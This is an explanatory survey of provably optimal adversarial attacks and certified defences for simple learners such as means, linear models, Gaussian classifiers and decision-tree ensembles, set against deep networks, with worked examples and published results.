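# Provably optimal attacks and defences: simple learners compared with deep networks

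## What does it take to call an attack or a defence optimal?

A machine-learning system takes its behaviour from examples. To build a spam filter, a developer collects messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. The developer passes these training data to a learner, a procedure that turns them into a model, which is a rule for labelling unmarked messages. The developer then evaluates the model on test data, which are examples not used in training. Standard theory assumes that training and test data come from the same source and that nobody has tampered with either. Spammers routinely break that assumption. Adversarial machine learning studies such tampering and the defences against it.

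Most of what the field knows comes from testing. Someone proposes a defence and others attack it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that defences which looked successful when published have often later failed against a new class of attack. For some simple learners, though, researchers can prove that no attack does more damage than a given one, or that no defence does better. Simple learners here are those whose training or predictions a person can analyse exactly, such as a mean, a linear model, a small decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule. Such proofs are rare for deep networks, the many-layered models behind image recognition and chatbots. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrast this with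 modern cryptography, which often relies on algorithms with formal security proofs. They know of no comparable proofs for widely used learning algorithms, and they describe many of the available protections as measures people adopt because they appear to work.

### Attackers and their budgets

An attacker can interfere before or after training. Poisoning means changing the training data to damage the resulting model. For example, a spammer might open accounts and mark junk as legitimate. A test-time attack, also called evasion, changes an input but not the model, as when a spammer rewrites a message until the filter lets it through.

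Defining the worst attack of either kind requires a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. The most important part for a proof is the budget, the limit on the attacker's changes. For a photograph, the budget might be a small amount by which each pixel may get lighter or darker. For poisoning, it is usually a number of training points, and it matters whether the attacker can rewrite existing points or only add new ones.

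The proofs tend to assume that the attacker knows a great deal. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the attacker the defender's algorithm and all the clean training data, following the old principle from cryptography that security should not depend on secrecy. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) adds the practical reason that an attacker who listens to the same network traffic as the monitor can rebuild roughly the same model. Also, a limit on the damage that a fully informed attacker can do holds for every less informed attacker with the same budget.

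### Two bounds that meet

The worst-case damage is the most harm that any attack within the threat model can do. Experiments alone cannot establish it because, as Kloft and Laskov argue, security concerns events that might happen, not only those that happen on average. The damage done by an attack that somebody actually carries out is only a lower bound on the worst case. An upper bound requires a proof, and a proved upper bound is called a certificate. If an attack does as much damage as the certificate allows, that amount is the worst-case damage and the attack is optimal.

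Suppose a learner receives 100 numbers between 0 and 1 and reports their mean. The clean numbers have a mean of 0.40, and at least five of them are 0. The attacker sees all the numbers, may replace any five with other numbers between 0 and 1, and wants to make the reported mean as high as possible.

Suppose the attacker picks five numbers that average 0.4 and changes each to 1. The sum rises by 3, from 2 to 5 for those five numbers, and the overall mean rises to 0.43. Someone who tested a few hundred random choices of five would see results scattered around 0.43, but could not tell from them how much more damage a better choice could do.

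Whatever the attacker does, the new sum is 40, minus the five numbers taken out, plus the five put in. The numbers taken out add up to at least 0 and the numbers put in add up to at most 5, so the sum cannot exceed 45 and the mean cannot exceed 0.45. This limit holds for every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. Replacing five zeros with five ones reaches the limit, so that attack is optimal. The attack that reached 0.43 did only three fifths of the possible damage.

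A small change to the threat model can change the best result an attacker can achieve. If the attacker could only append five numbers, the highest possible mean would be 45/105, or about 0.429. If the numbers had no upper limit, replacing a single one could raise the mean as high as the attacker liked, so there would be no maximum to prove.

A certificate can also be true but loose. Suppose all 100 clean numbers are exactly 0.40. The ceiling of 0.45 still holds, but there are no zeros to remove, so the best attack reaches only 0.43. The argument for 0.45 in effect replaces the real problem with a relaxation, an easier problem in which five zeros are always available. A relaxation contains every solution of the original problem, so its maximum may be too high but never too low.

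A verifier is a program for certifying claims, such as the claim that no permitted attack lifts the mean above 0.44. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. A verifier that uses only the general ceiling of 0.45 is sound but incomplete, because it cannot confirm the true 0.44 claim for the data set of identical numbers. This is easy to fix here, because the exact maximum is (40 − s + 5)/100 for every such data set with a clean sum of 40, where s is the sum of the five smallest clean numbers.

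For neural networks, the repair takes a lot of computation. The same distinction applies to verification tools, which are either incomplete or complete. As Tjeng and colleagues describe them, incomplete verifiers reason about a region somewhat larger than the set of outputs the attacker can produce, so they leave some safe inputs undecided. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a successful attack or a certificate for every input, but with a time limit it also leaves some inputs undecided.

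The robust error is the share of inputs that the model already misclassifies or that an attacker within the budget can make it misclassify. It is known exactly when every test input has either a successful attack or a certificate that none exists within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues achieved this for one small network that read handwritten digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. They found an attack on 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest.

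### How a solver produces both bounds

They used mixed-integer programming, which recurs throughout this subject. Solving a mixed-integer program means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The whole numbers represent choices. In the example of the mean, each of the 100 numbers has an unknown that is 1 if the attacker replaces it and 0 if not, and these unknowns can add up to at most 5.

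Many neural networks fit the format as well. Their basic unit, the ReLU, passes its input x on when x is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If x can range from some negative l to some positive u, one extra unknown a, equal to 0 or 1, captures the output y exactly:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces y = x, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. Letting a take any value from 0 to 1 gives a relaxation that is much easier to solve.

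Solvers handle such problems with branch and bound, which Gamrath's *Heuristic and Exact Search in Mixed-Integer Programming* traces to Land and Doig in 1960 and Dakin in 1965. For example, suppose an attacker has ten hours to falsify records. Record A takes six hours and adds 9 units of damage. Records B and C take five hours each and add 7 units each. An attacker who starts with the most damaging record picks A, does 9 units of damage and has no time for another.

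The solver first drops the whole-number requirement. The maximum damage is then 14.6, from falsifying all of A and four fifths of B. This is an upper bound on the damage any real attack can do, although no real attack can falsify part of a record. Next the solver splits the problem on record A. If the attacker leaves A alone, there is time to falsify both B and C, a real attack that does 14 units of damage. If the attacker falsifies A, the relaxed maximum is again 14.6. Damage comes in whole units here, so that branch can yield at most 14, and the solver discards it without exploring it further because it can't beat the attack already found. No branches remain, so the optimum is 14, which is 5 units more than the greedy attack achieved.

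Throughout the search, the solver keeps an attack, which is the best solution so far, and a certificate, which is the highest value still possible in any branch. *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, a primer from the solver maker Gurobi, calls these the incumbent and the best bound, and calls the difference between them the gap. A gap of zero proves that the attack is optimal. If time runs out first, both values remain valid and the optimal value lies between them. Solvers do run out of time, because each yes-or-no unknown can double the number of branches.

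### Optimal against whom?

No attack can do more than 0.45 of damage to the mean, but the learner could have reported some other summary of the same numbers, which might move less. An attack is optimal if its damage equals the worst-case damage against a stated defender. A defence is optimal if its worst-case damage is the lowest that any defence in a stated class can reach.

Whether an attack or a defence is optimal depends on the stated assumptions, as a small game shows. An operator trains a model on two data feeds and has time to inspect one of them. An attacker can poison one feed, which does 1 unit of damage if the operator doesn't inspect that feed and none otherwise. If the operator always inspects the first feed, the optimal attack is to poison the second. Always inspecting the second feed is no better, so if these are the only two defences allowed, both are optimal even though the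 attacker can do the full 1 unit of damage against either. If the operator may also choose by tossing a fair coin, and the attacker knows this but cannot see how the coin lands, the worst-case damage falls to one half on average. No other odds do better, because the attacker would poison the feed that the operator inspects less often.

The attacker can also toss a coin, and then does damage of one half on average whatever the operator does. When both sides toss a coin, neither can gain by changing its plan alone. An attack and a defence that are each optimal against the other form a saddle point.

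Without the coins, the damage depends on who moves first. It is 1 if the operator commits first and the attacker sees the choice, and 0 if the order is reversed. Moving second never hurts, because a player who has seen the opponent's move can still do whatever he would have done without seeing it. So the damage an attacker can guarantee by moving first (the max-min) is at most the damage he can do when the defender moves first (the min-max). At a saddle point the two are equal, so the order doesn't matter.

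The inequality can also be used to produce certificates. In the poisoning problem of Steinhardt and colleagues, the attacker adds points to the training data, and the learner then picks the model with the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits the data. Finding the worst set of points is hard because each set leads to a different model. So they fix the model first and then choose the points. By the inequality, this swap can only raise the loss, so the result is a valid ceiling on what any attack can achieve. The ceiling is easy to compute because the worst attack on a fixed model repeats the single most damaging point that the defence lets through, up to the limit on added points. Every model they try gives a ceiling, and the bad points they collect form a real attack. They prove that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the global minimum),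 the gap between the lowest ceiling and the loss from this attack shrinks towards zero for large data sets.

Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker cares about loss on test data, while the learner minimises loss on training data. The swap requires both sides to compete over the same quantity. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes how the attacker instead maximises an approximate upper bound on the test loss, which is a multiple of the loss on the combined training data. The certificate is therefore approximate, and bounds the test loss only if there is enough data for test and training loss to be close and only if removing outliers has little effect on the clean data. The gap measures how good the search is, but doesn't test either assumption.

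### What a proof needs

The proof for the mean worked because four conditions held. The goal was expressed as a number. The set of attacks was limited, unlike in a threat model where a user may type anything into a chatbot. A known formula gave the model from the data, so anyone could calculate the effect of replacing a value without retraining. Finally, the worst case could be solved, or at least bounded from above.

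An early statement of this as a general programme came from Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*. Kloft and Laskov later set it out in four steps:

1. Describe the learner and the attack formally, including what each side wants and what the attacker knows.
2. State the attacker's constraints, such as the share of the traffic under his control or the number of false alarms he may cause.
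3. Find the optimal attack, either by proof or by solving an optimisation problem numerically.
4. Bound what the attacker gains from it.

They derived both the best poisoning attack and a limit on its effect for a network monitor that flags any traffic too far from the mean of the traffic it has already accepted.

When the third step is done numerically, the attack is proven optimal only if the solver closes its gap. A search that merely stops improving yields a heuristic attack. A worse attack may exist, so a bound on the gain from the heuristic one does not bound the worst case. Kloft and Laskov found it hard to imagine an analysis that would be meaningful for any attack in every circumstance, and concluded that useful analyses must treat specific attacks on specific learners. The four steps also do not include choosing a defence. Proving a defence optimal requires bounding the worst case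 for every rival in the class, or finding one argument that covers all of them.

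## What are the best attack on a linear model and the best defence of it?

Research on optimal evasion began with spam filters. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi and colleagues assigned a penalty to each change a spammer makes to a message. They calculated which changes would get a given message past a filter that adds up the evidence from individual words, at the lowest total penalty, and then designed a filter that anticipates those changes. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek considered a spammer who does not know the filter's settings but can send it test messages. They proved that for linear filters, a manageable number of test messages is enough to find an altered message that gets through with a total penalty within a fixed factor of the lowest possible.

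If the attacker does know the settings of a linear model, a short calculation gives the optimal attack.

### The optimal attack

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input, such as a word count or the brightness of a pixel, by its own weight, then adds the results and an offset b. It predicts +1 if this score, w·x + b, is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an input whose true label is y, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right.

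A test-time attacker replaces x with x + d. The margin then changes by y(w·d), which does not depend on x. So the attacker needs the perturbation d that lowers the margin most within the budget e, and the answer depends on how the budget measures size. Three measures are common:

- Under the l∞ norm, every feature may change by up to e. Each feature can lower the margin by at most e times its absolute weight, so the total fall is at most e times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches this limit by moving every feature the full distance in the harmful direction.
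- Under the l2 norm, the straight-line length of d may be up to e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the margin falls by at most e times the length of w, and a move directly along or against w achieves this.
- Under the l1 norm, the absolute changes may add up to e. Each unit of change lowers the margin by at most the largest absolute weight, so the attacker spends the whole budget on that feature.

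In all three cases the margin falls by exactly e‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·d over all d of size 1. The l∞ and l1 norms are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual. The attack reaches the upper bound, so it is optimal, and the attacker finds it without any search. The same formula gives an exact certificate, since the size of the smallest change that brings a correctly labelled input to the boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖*.

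Take w = (3, −4), b = 0 and the input x = (2, 1) with label +1. The margin is 6 − 4 = 2.

| Norm for the budget | Dual norm of w | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Perturbation | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−2/7, +2/7) | (12/7, 9/7) |
| l2 | 5 | 0.4 | (−0.24, +0.32) | (1.76, 1.32) |
| l1 | 4 | 0.5 | (0, +0.5) | (2, 1.5) |

All three new inputs have a score of zero, and any further step in the same direction flips the label.

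With many features, the optimal attack can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.01 can shift the score by 1. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.01. Testing this model with random noise would therefore underestimate the worst case by a factor of about 100.

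A linear model can also predict a number instead of a class. Its loss is then usually the squared error, (y − w·x)², leaving out the offset. The attacker can move the prediction by up to e‖w‖* in either direction and does best by moving it away from y, so the worst-case loss is

(|y − w·x| + e‖w‖*)²

Suppose the weights above predict 2 where the true value is 3. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.1 can push the prediction down to 1.5, which raises the squared error from 1 to 2.25.

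### Training against the optimal attack

Because the worst-case loss has a formula, a developer can train against it directly. Robust training, usually called adversarial training, looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to every training example. Developers of deep networks have to search for those changes again and again during training, and may miss the worst ones. For linear classifiers, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, replace the search with the dual norm. With the common logistic loss, the task is to minimise the average of

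log(1 + exp(−(m − e‖w‖*)))

over the training examples, where m is the margin of each example before the attack.

Finding the weights that minimise the worst-case loss is a convex problem. For any fixed set of perturbations the loss is a convex function of the weights, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. A solver can therefore find the global minimum, which is an optimal defence among linear models for these training examples and this loss. It may not have the lowest robust error on new data, because the training examples are only a sample and the logistic loss stands in for the number of errors, which is not convex and is much harder to minimise.

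Robust training also turns out to resemble something statisticians have long done for other reasons. To stop a model from fitting noise, they add a penalty on large weights, a practice called regularisation. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero. Multiplying out the worst-case loss for regression gives

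(y − w·x)² + 2e‖w‖*·|y − w·x| + e²‖w‖*²

The first term is the ordinary loss and the last is a penalty on the weights. For an l2 attacker, the result resembles ridge regression. For an l∞ attacker, it resembles lasso, because the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The middle term has no counterpart in either method. It makes the penalty heavier when the errors are larger, so the penalty adapts to noisy data, whereas lasso's penalty has to be set according to the noise. Consistent with this, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) finds that a developer can choose the budget without knowing how noisy the data are.

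This makes robust training attractive even where nobody expects an attack. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to predict a trait of wheat from the genomes of 504 lines. Their solver, which solves a series of reweighted ridge regressions, took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day. The model explained 35% of the variation in the trait with a default budget, compared with 38% for a lasso model tuned by cross-validation.

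For support vector machines, a family of linear classifiers, the match with regularisation can be exact. Their loss is 1 minus the margin when the margin is below 1, and zero otherwise. Suppose the attacker has one budget c to divide among the training examples. Each unit of it raises the total loss by at most ‖w‖*. If the model misclassifies at least one example, the attacker can reach that limit by using the whole budget on that example. The worst-case total is then the ordinary total plus c‖w‖*, which is the objective of a regularised support vector machine. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved this equivalence for data that no linear classifier separates perfectly. If each example instead has its own budget e, the term e‖w‖* stays inside the loss, so an example with a large enough margin adds no penalty.

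Recent work extends the formula to kernel regression, which fits a linear model to a long, possibly infinite, list of features computed from the input, so its predictions can be nonlinear in the input. Finding the best attack on the input is then generally intractable. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) let the attacker change the computed features instead. The worst-case loss again has a simple form, (|y − f(x)| + e‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm kernel methods use to measure the size of the function f. Training is still convex.

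Allowing any change to the features is a relaxation, because most such changes do not correspond to a real input. The resulting upper bound on the damage from changing the input may therefore be loose. With the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between the features of x and x′ is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For γ = 1 and a feature budget of 0.5, the bound holds for every input within about 0.365 of x.

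Regularised models do not fit their training data exactly, and *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) suggests that this is necessary for robustness. It considers estimates of a smooth function that pass exactly or nearly through every training point. If the fit is close enough, the worst-case error is much larger than that of the best estimate without this restriction, whichever training algorithm is used. The error may also fail to shrink to zero with more data, even when the perturbations are much smaller.

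### A saddle point for two Gaussian classes

Robust training gives the best linear model for a given sample. Proving that no classifier of any kind does better requires an assumption about where the data come from. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the inputs in each follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. Class +1 is centred at μ and class −1 at −μ. The attacker may move any input a straight-line distance of up to e, which is less than |μ|, the distance from each centre to the origin.

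Consider an attacker who moves every input of class +1 by e in the direction of −μ and every input of class −1 by e in the direction of μ. This shifts both clouds without changing their shape, and their centres are now only |μ| − e from the origin. The defender faces an ordinary classification problem with two clouds that are closer together. No classifier can do better than to pick the more probable class for each input, which here is the class with the nearer centre. That rule is sign(μ·x), and its error is

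Φ(−(|μ| − e)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. So every classifier has at least this much robust error, however complex it is.

Suppose the defender commits to the linear classifier sign(μ·x). Its weights are μ, so the optimal l2 attack moves each input by e along or against μ. This is the attack from the previous paragraph, and it produces the same error. The lower bound on error for all classifiers therefore equals the worst-case error of this one, so the attack and the classifier form a saddle point.

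With |μ| = 2, σ = 1 and an attack budget of e = 0.5, the error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%, without an attacker and Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%, with one. The attacker can force an error of at least 6.7% on any defender, and a defender who uses sign(μ·x) never has a higher error than that. If the budget were |μ| or more, the attacker could make the clouds coincide and the defender could only guess.

The defence here, sign(μ·x), is also the most accurate classifier when there is no attacker. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, credit this case to earlier work that used optimal transport, a theory of moving one distribution onto another that also yields bounds for arbitrary distributions. Their own results concern classes of unequal size, where the defence does reduce accuracy on unattacked inputs.

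### When robustness costs accuracy

If one class is rarer, the most accurate boundary between the clouds moves towards the rarer one. The shift of both clouds is still the optimal attack on any boundary at right angles to μ, so the argument above still produces a saddle point. But the optimal boundary under attack is no longer the most accurate one without an attack. For σ = 1 and a share π of inputs in class +1, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the optimal robust classifier is

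sign( (1 − e/|μ|) μ·x − ½ ln((1 − π)/π) )

This is the most accurate classifier for two clouds whose centres are each e closer to the origin. They illustrate it with |μ| = 1, e = 0.5 and only 20% of inputs in class +1. Their formula gives the following errors:

| Rule | Distance of the boundary from the origin | Error without an attacker | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
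| Optimal robust classifier | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predict the common class | none | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the most accurate classifier does worse than a rule that ignores the input. The robust classifier does slightly better than that rule, but its boundary lies beyond the centre of the rarer class. Even without an attack, it misses 65% of that class, compared with 38% for the most accurate classifier. If the rarer class were fraud or a disease, the extra missed cases would be a serious drawback for a reduction of about two percentage points in robust error.

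Dobriban and colleagues also prove a stronger result by a different method. For any classifier, there is a linear one with its boundary at right angles to μ that does at least as well both with and without an attacker. In the proof, the attacker in effect expands the classifier's error region by e in every direction. Among all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability from this expansion. Moving the boundary from 0.69 to 1.39 therefore gives the best possible combinations of accuracy and robustness. Neither a deep network nor more training data can improve on them for data from this distribution.

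With three classes, the optimal defence can be a classifier that never predicts one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three classes on a line, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. The most accurate classifier assigns an interval in the middle to the middle class, but the attacker can push inputs across either edge of that interval. Never predicting the middle class can therefore give a lower robust error. A small change in the set-up can make the optimal classifier jump from one form to the other.

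An l∞ attacker can force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when the two classes are the same size. Suppose one feature averages +2 or −2 depending on the class and another only +0.3 or −0.3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate classifier uses both features, with weights in the ratio 2 to 0.3. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can remove the difference between the classes in the weaker feature, so the optimal robust classifier ignores it. Ignoring it raises the error without an attack from 2.2% to 2.3%, but lowers the error under attack from 7.3% to 6.7%.

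Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, show that the loss of accuracy is also small when features are correlated. They prove that, for equal classes and small budgets, the optimal robust classifier loses accuracy at most in proportion to e², and that this loss vanishes quickly as the classes move apart. They conclude that robust classifiers with almost perfect accuracy are possible in theory, although practical algorithms rarely achieve this. These results do not settle whether deep networks lose accuracy for the same reasons.

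The two clouds may also differ in spread. For one such case, Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, give an exact formula for the optimal robust linear classifier. This classifier's offset always differs from that of the most accurate linear classifier. It is optimal only among linear classifiers, and the most accurate boundary between clouds of unequal spread is curved.

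For regression, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, work out when accuracy and robustness conflict. They assume Gaussian inputs and outputs equal to w₀·x plus Gaussian noise, for some true weights w₀. The prediction errors are then also Gaussian, and averaging the worst-case loss over them gives

E + 2√(2/π)·e‖w‖*·√E + e²‖w‖*²

where E is the mean squared error without an attacker. If E is 1 and ‖w‖* is 5, a budget of 0.1 roughly doubles the error, to 2.05.

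The true weights minimise E, but weights of zero minimise ‖w‖*, so the defence has to compromise. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that the weights minimising the sum of e²‖w‖*² and the increase in E over its lowest value are optimal up to a constant factor. Their result holds for any norm and any correlations between the features, but only because they accept this constant factor, which the classification results above don't have.

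How much accuracy is lost in the compromise depends on how the true weights are spread over the features. In one example, the features are in order of decreasing variance and the square of the k-th true weight shrinks like 1/k^δ. If δ is greater than 1, the sum of the squared weights stays finite however many features there are, and a model can be both accurate and robust. If δ is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit as features are added. An l2 attacker can then exploit many features that hardly vary in normal data and so contribute little to accuracy. For suitably small attack budgets, some models resist the attack, but no highly accurate model does, including the true model.

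### Boundaries that are flat only nearby

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, looked for a saddle point by assuming that the classifier's boundary is flat near every input, rather than assuming Gaussian data or a linear model. In their game the classifier is already trained, and the labels it gives to unaltered inputs count as correct. The attacker and the defender each add a vector of length at most e to the input. The attacker can choose a different vector for each input, but the defender must use the same vector for all of them or draw it from the same distribution each time, because in practice a defender receives only the altered input and does not know the correct label.

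Near each input, the classifier behaves like a linear model whose weights are its gradient, the slopes of the score with respect to each feature. The optimal attack is therefore the dual-norm attack with the gradient in place of w, already known as the fast gradient method. It is optimal against every permitted defence because the attacker cannot influence how much the defender's vector shifts the score. The best defence against this attack is the vector that keeps the largest share of inputs correctly classified.

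For example, suppose a classifier labels numbers by their sign and e is 1. If 70% of the inputs are at 0.5 and the rest at −3, an attacker can make an undefended classifier mislabel the 70%. Adding 0.6 to every input protects them all. If the rest are at −0.5 instead, any shift that protects one group leaves the other exposed, so the best defence protects only the 70%. Pal and Vidal present their defence as a form of randomised smoothing, in which the defender draws the shift vector at random from all the equally good ones, but they note that a fixed vector works just as well.

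Tests of the attack and defence used small convolutional networks that told two handwritten digits apart. The defence raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2% against the fast gradient method, and from 71.9% to 94.0% against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps. Projected gradient descent is normally the stronger attack on deep networks. It was weaker here, probably because the rules of the game score each input on the linear approximation rather than on the network itself.

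Pal and Vidal assume that no input lies within 2e of a bend in the boundary, where e is the budget. They argue that this is reasonable for ReLU networks because the bends have no volume. However, the zones within 2e of a bend do have volume, and they grow with e. The class of defences is also narrow, since the defender may not retrain the classifier or treat inputs differently.

### When rounding breaks the proof

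Even for a linear model, the certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the example with w = (3, −4), the exact l2 distance to the boundary is 0.4. Standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent 0.4 exactly and uses a number about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ larger, so the distance a program certifies is slightly larger than the true one.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, turn such errors into attacks. They move an input towards the boundary by the certified distance, then try many neighbouring floating-point numbers until one flips the label. The flip counts as a success under their weak test if the size of the perturbation, computed with ordinary rounding, does not exceed the certified distance, and under their strong test if a proved upper bound on its true size does not exceed that distance.

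If the certificates were sound, the attack's success rate would be zero. On random linear classifiers with up to 100 features, the rate levelled off at about 50% under the weak test and 5% under the strong one. Jin and colleagues also trained 45 linear support vector machines, one for each pair of handwritten digits. Under the weak test, the attack succeeded at least once against 44 of them, on up to 23% of the images. Under the strong test, it succeeded at least once against 11, on at most 0.16% of the images.

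Certificates for neural networks failed too. Jin and colleagues found adversarial images for an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units, then used a verifier based on mixed-integer programming to check whether any attack of that size existed. For 1,531 of 9,671 images, the verifier certified that none existed. They used only the weak test in this experiment, so rounding in the measured size of the perturbation may explain part of this failure.

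Many of these violations are too small to matter. An attacker gains almost nothing from a perturbation that is smaller than the certified distance only in the thirteenth decimal place. But rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Using very large inputs and very small weights, Jin and colleagues produced an error of about 1,000 in the certified distance of a linear model. Subtracting a small safety margin from every certified distance will therefore not always work.

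Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic instead. The program replaces each number with an interval that contains the exact value, and after every operation it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. It then reports the lower end of the final interval as the certified distance. They prove that this restores soundness if the original certificate is sound in exact arithmetic and every operation has such an interval version. The certified distance may now be slightly shorter than the true one, so the certificate is no longer complete. When they repeated the attack on random linear classifiers with these certificates, it never succeeded under either test.

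## Do decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers allow the same proofs?

A linear classifier has one flat boundary, so a single formula gives the shortest way across it. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers are just as easy to explain, but their boundaries consist of many flat pieces. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, describe a test-time attack that works on both. Both models divide the space of inputs into flat-sided convex regions and give every input in a region the same label. The attacker finds the nearest point in each region whose label differs from the original input's, then picks the nearest of those points. Finding the nearest point in one region is a convex problem that a solver handles quickly. The attack is optimal if the attacker has time to search all the regions, and the number of regions depends heavily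 on the model.

### From one tree to many

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 1 is below 3, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a label. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. Suppose the input is (2, 6) and a leaf with a different label covers inputs whose first feature is at least 3 and whose second is at most 4. The nearest point in that box is (3, 4), which is a change of 2 under the l∞ norm and about 2.24 under l2. Repeating this for every leaf with a different label and taking the smallest result gives the exact minimum change that alters the tree's label, so a tree with 1,000 leaves needs fewer than 1,000 of these short calculations.

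Developers usually get better accuracy by adding up the outputs of many trees. The simplest such ensembles consist of stumps, which are trees with only one question. Take the input (0.5, 0.8) of class + and three stumps:

- Stump A adds 3 if feature 1 is at least 0.4, and −1 otherwise.
- Stump B adds −2 if feature 1 is at least 0.7, and 1 otherwise.
- Stump C adds 2 if feature 2 is at least 0.5, and −2 otherwise.

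The total is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and a positive total means class +. With an l∞ budget of 0.2, the attacker can move feature 1 anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and feature 2 anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Changing one feature doesn't reduce the budget for the other, so the attacker can treat them separately. The lowest possible sum for stumps A and B is 0, reached when feature 1 is just below 0.4, and stump C adds 2 everywhere in the attacker's range. The total therefore cannot fall below 2, and no attack within this budget succeeds.

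*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows that this calculation takes time proportional to T log T for T stumps. The program only has to sort the thresholds for each feature and check the intervals between them. Under l1 or l2, the features share one budget, so the attacker has to solve a packing problem to decide how to divide it among them.

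Deeper trees test different features along the same path, so the attacker can no longer treat the features separately. An ensemble of T trees with L leaves each can have up to L^T regions, one for every combination of leaves. Ten trees with 16 leaves each allow about a trillion combinations, although Yang and colleagues find that most are empty in real forests.

No fast algorithm is likely to work for every ensemble. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that the problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also give fast solutions to many famous problems that have none so far. They start from a logical puzzle that asks for a way to make all of its m clauses, such as "a or not b or c", true. They turn each clause into a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. The outputs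 add up to m if every clause is true, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause is false. Finding any input with a positive total, however far from the original input, therefore solves the puzzle.

Optimal attacks may be easier to find for ensembles trained on real data than for this puzzle. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the attack as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no unknown for each distinct question in the trees, and applied it to models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The solver found optimal attacks on an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees (trained one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it) and on a random forest of 80 trees. Both models misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, compared with 1.5% for linear models, but were easier to attack than any other model in the comparison. The ranking is not fully proven, because the neural network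 and one other model were tested only with heuristic attacks.

Kantchelian and colleagues then retrained the boosted trees on more than 11 million altered images, each with up to 28 changed pixels. The new model made slightly fewer errors on unaltered images, and the attacker seemed to need to change more pixels to fool it. But the solver had not finished after a day, so this apparent improvement is based on the best attacks it found within an hour. Under the other three measures of size (l1, l2 and l∞), the retrained model was easier to attack than the original.

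### Training trees that a program can certify

Andriushchenko and Hein avoid the hard problem by training against a certificate. Their relaxation lets the attacker choose the worst reachable leaf of each tree separately. In the example with three stumps, this gives −1 − 2 + 2 = −1, which is too low to certify the input even though the true minimum is 2. An attack that achieved −1 would need feature 1 to be both below 0.4 and at least 0.7. However, the bound is fast to compute, and training against it favours ensembles for which it is nearly exact.

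The table shows some of their results for pairs of classes, with features scaled to between 0 and 1. Each cell gives the error without an attacker, followed by the exact robust error. For the trees, the robust error was computed with a version of Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program.

| Data | l∞ budget | Ordinary stumps | Robust stumps | Ordinary trees | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
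| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9%, 98.5% | 5.1%, 10.9% | 0.7%, 81.0% | 0.7%, 6.6% |
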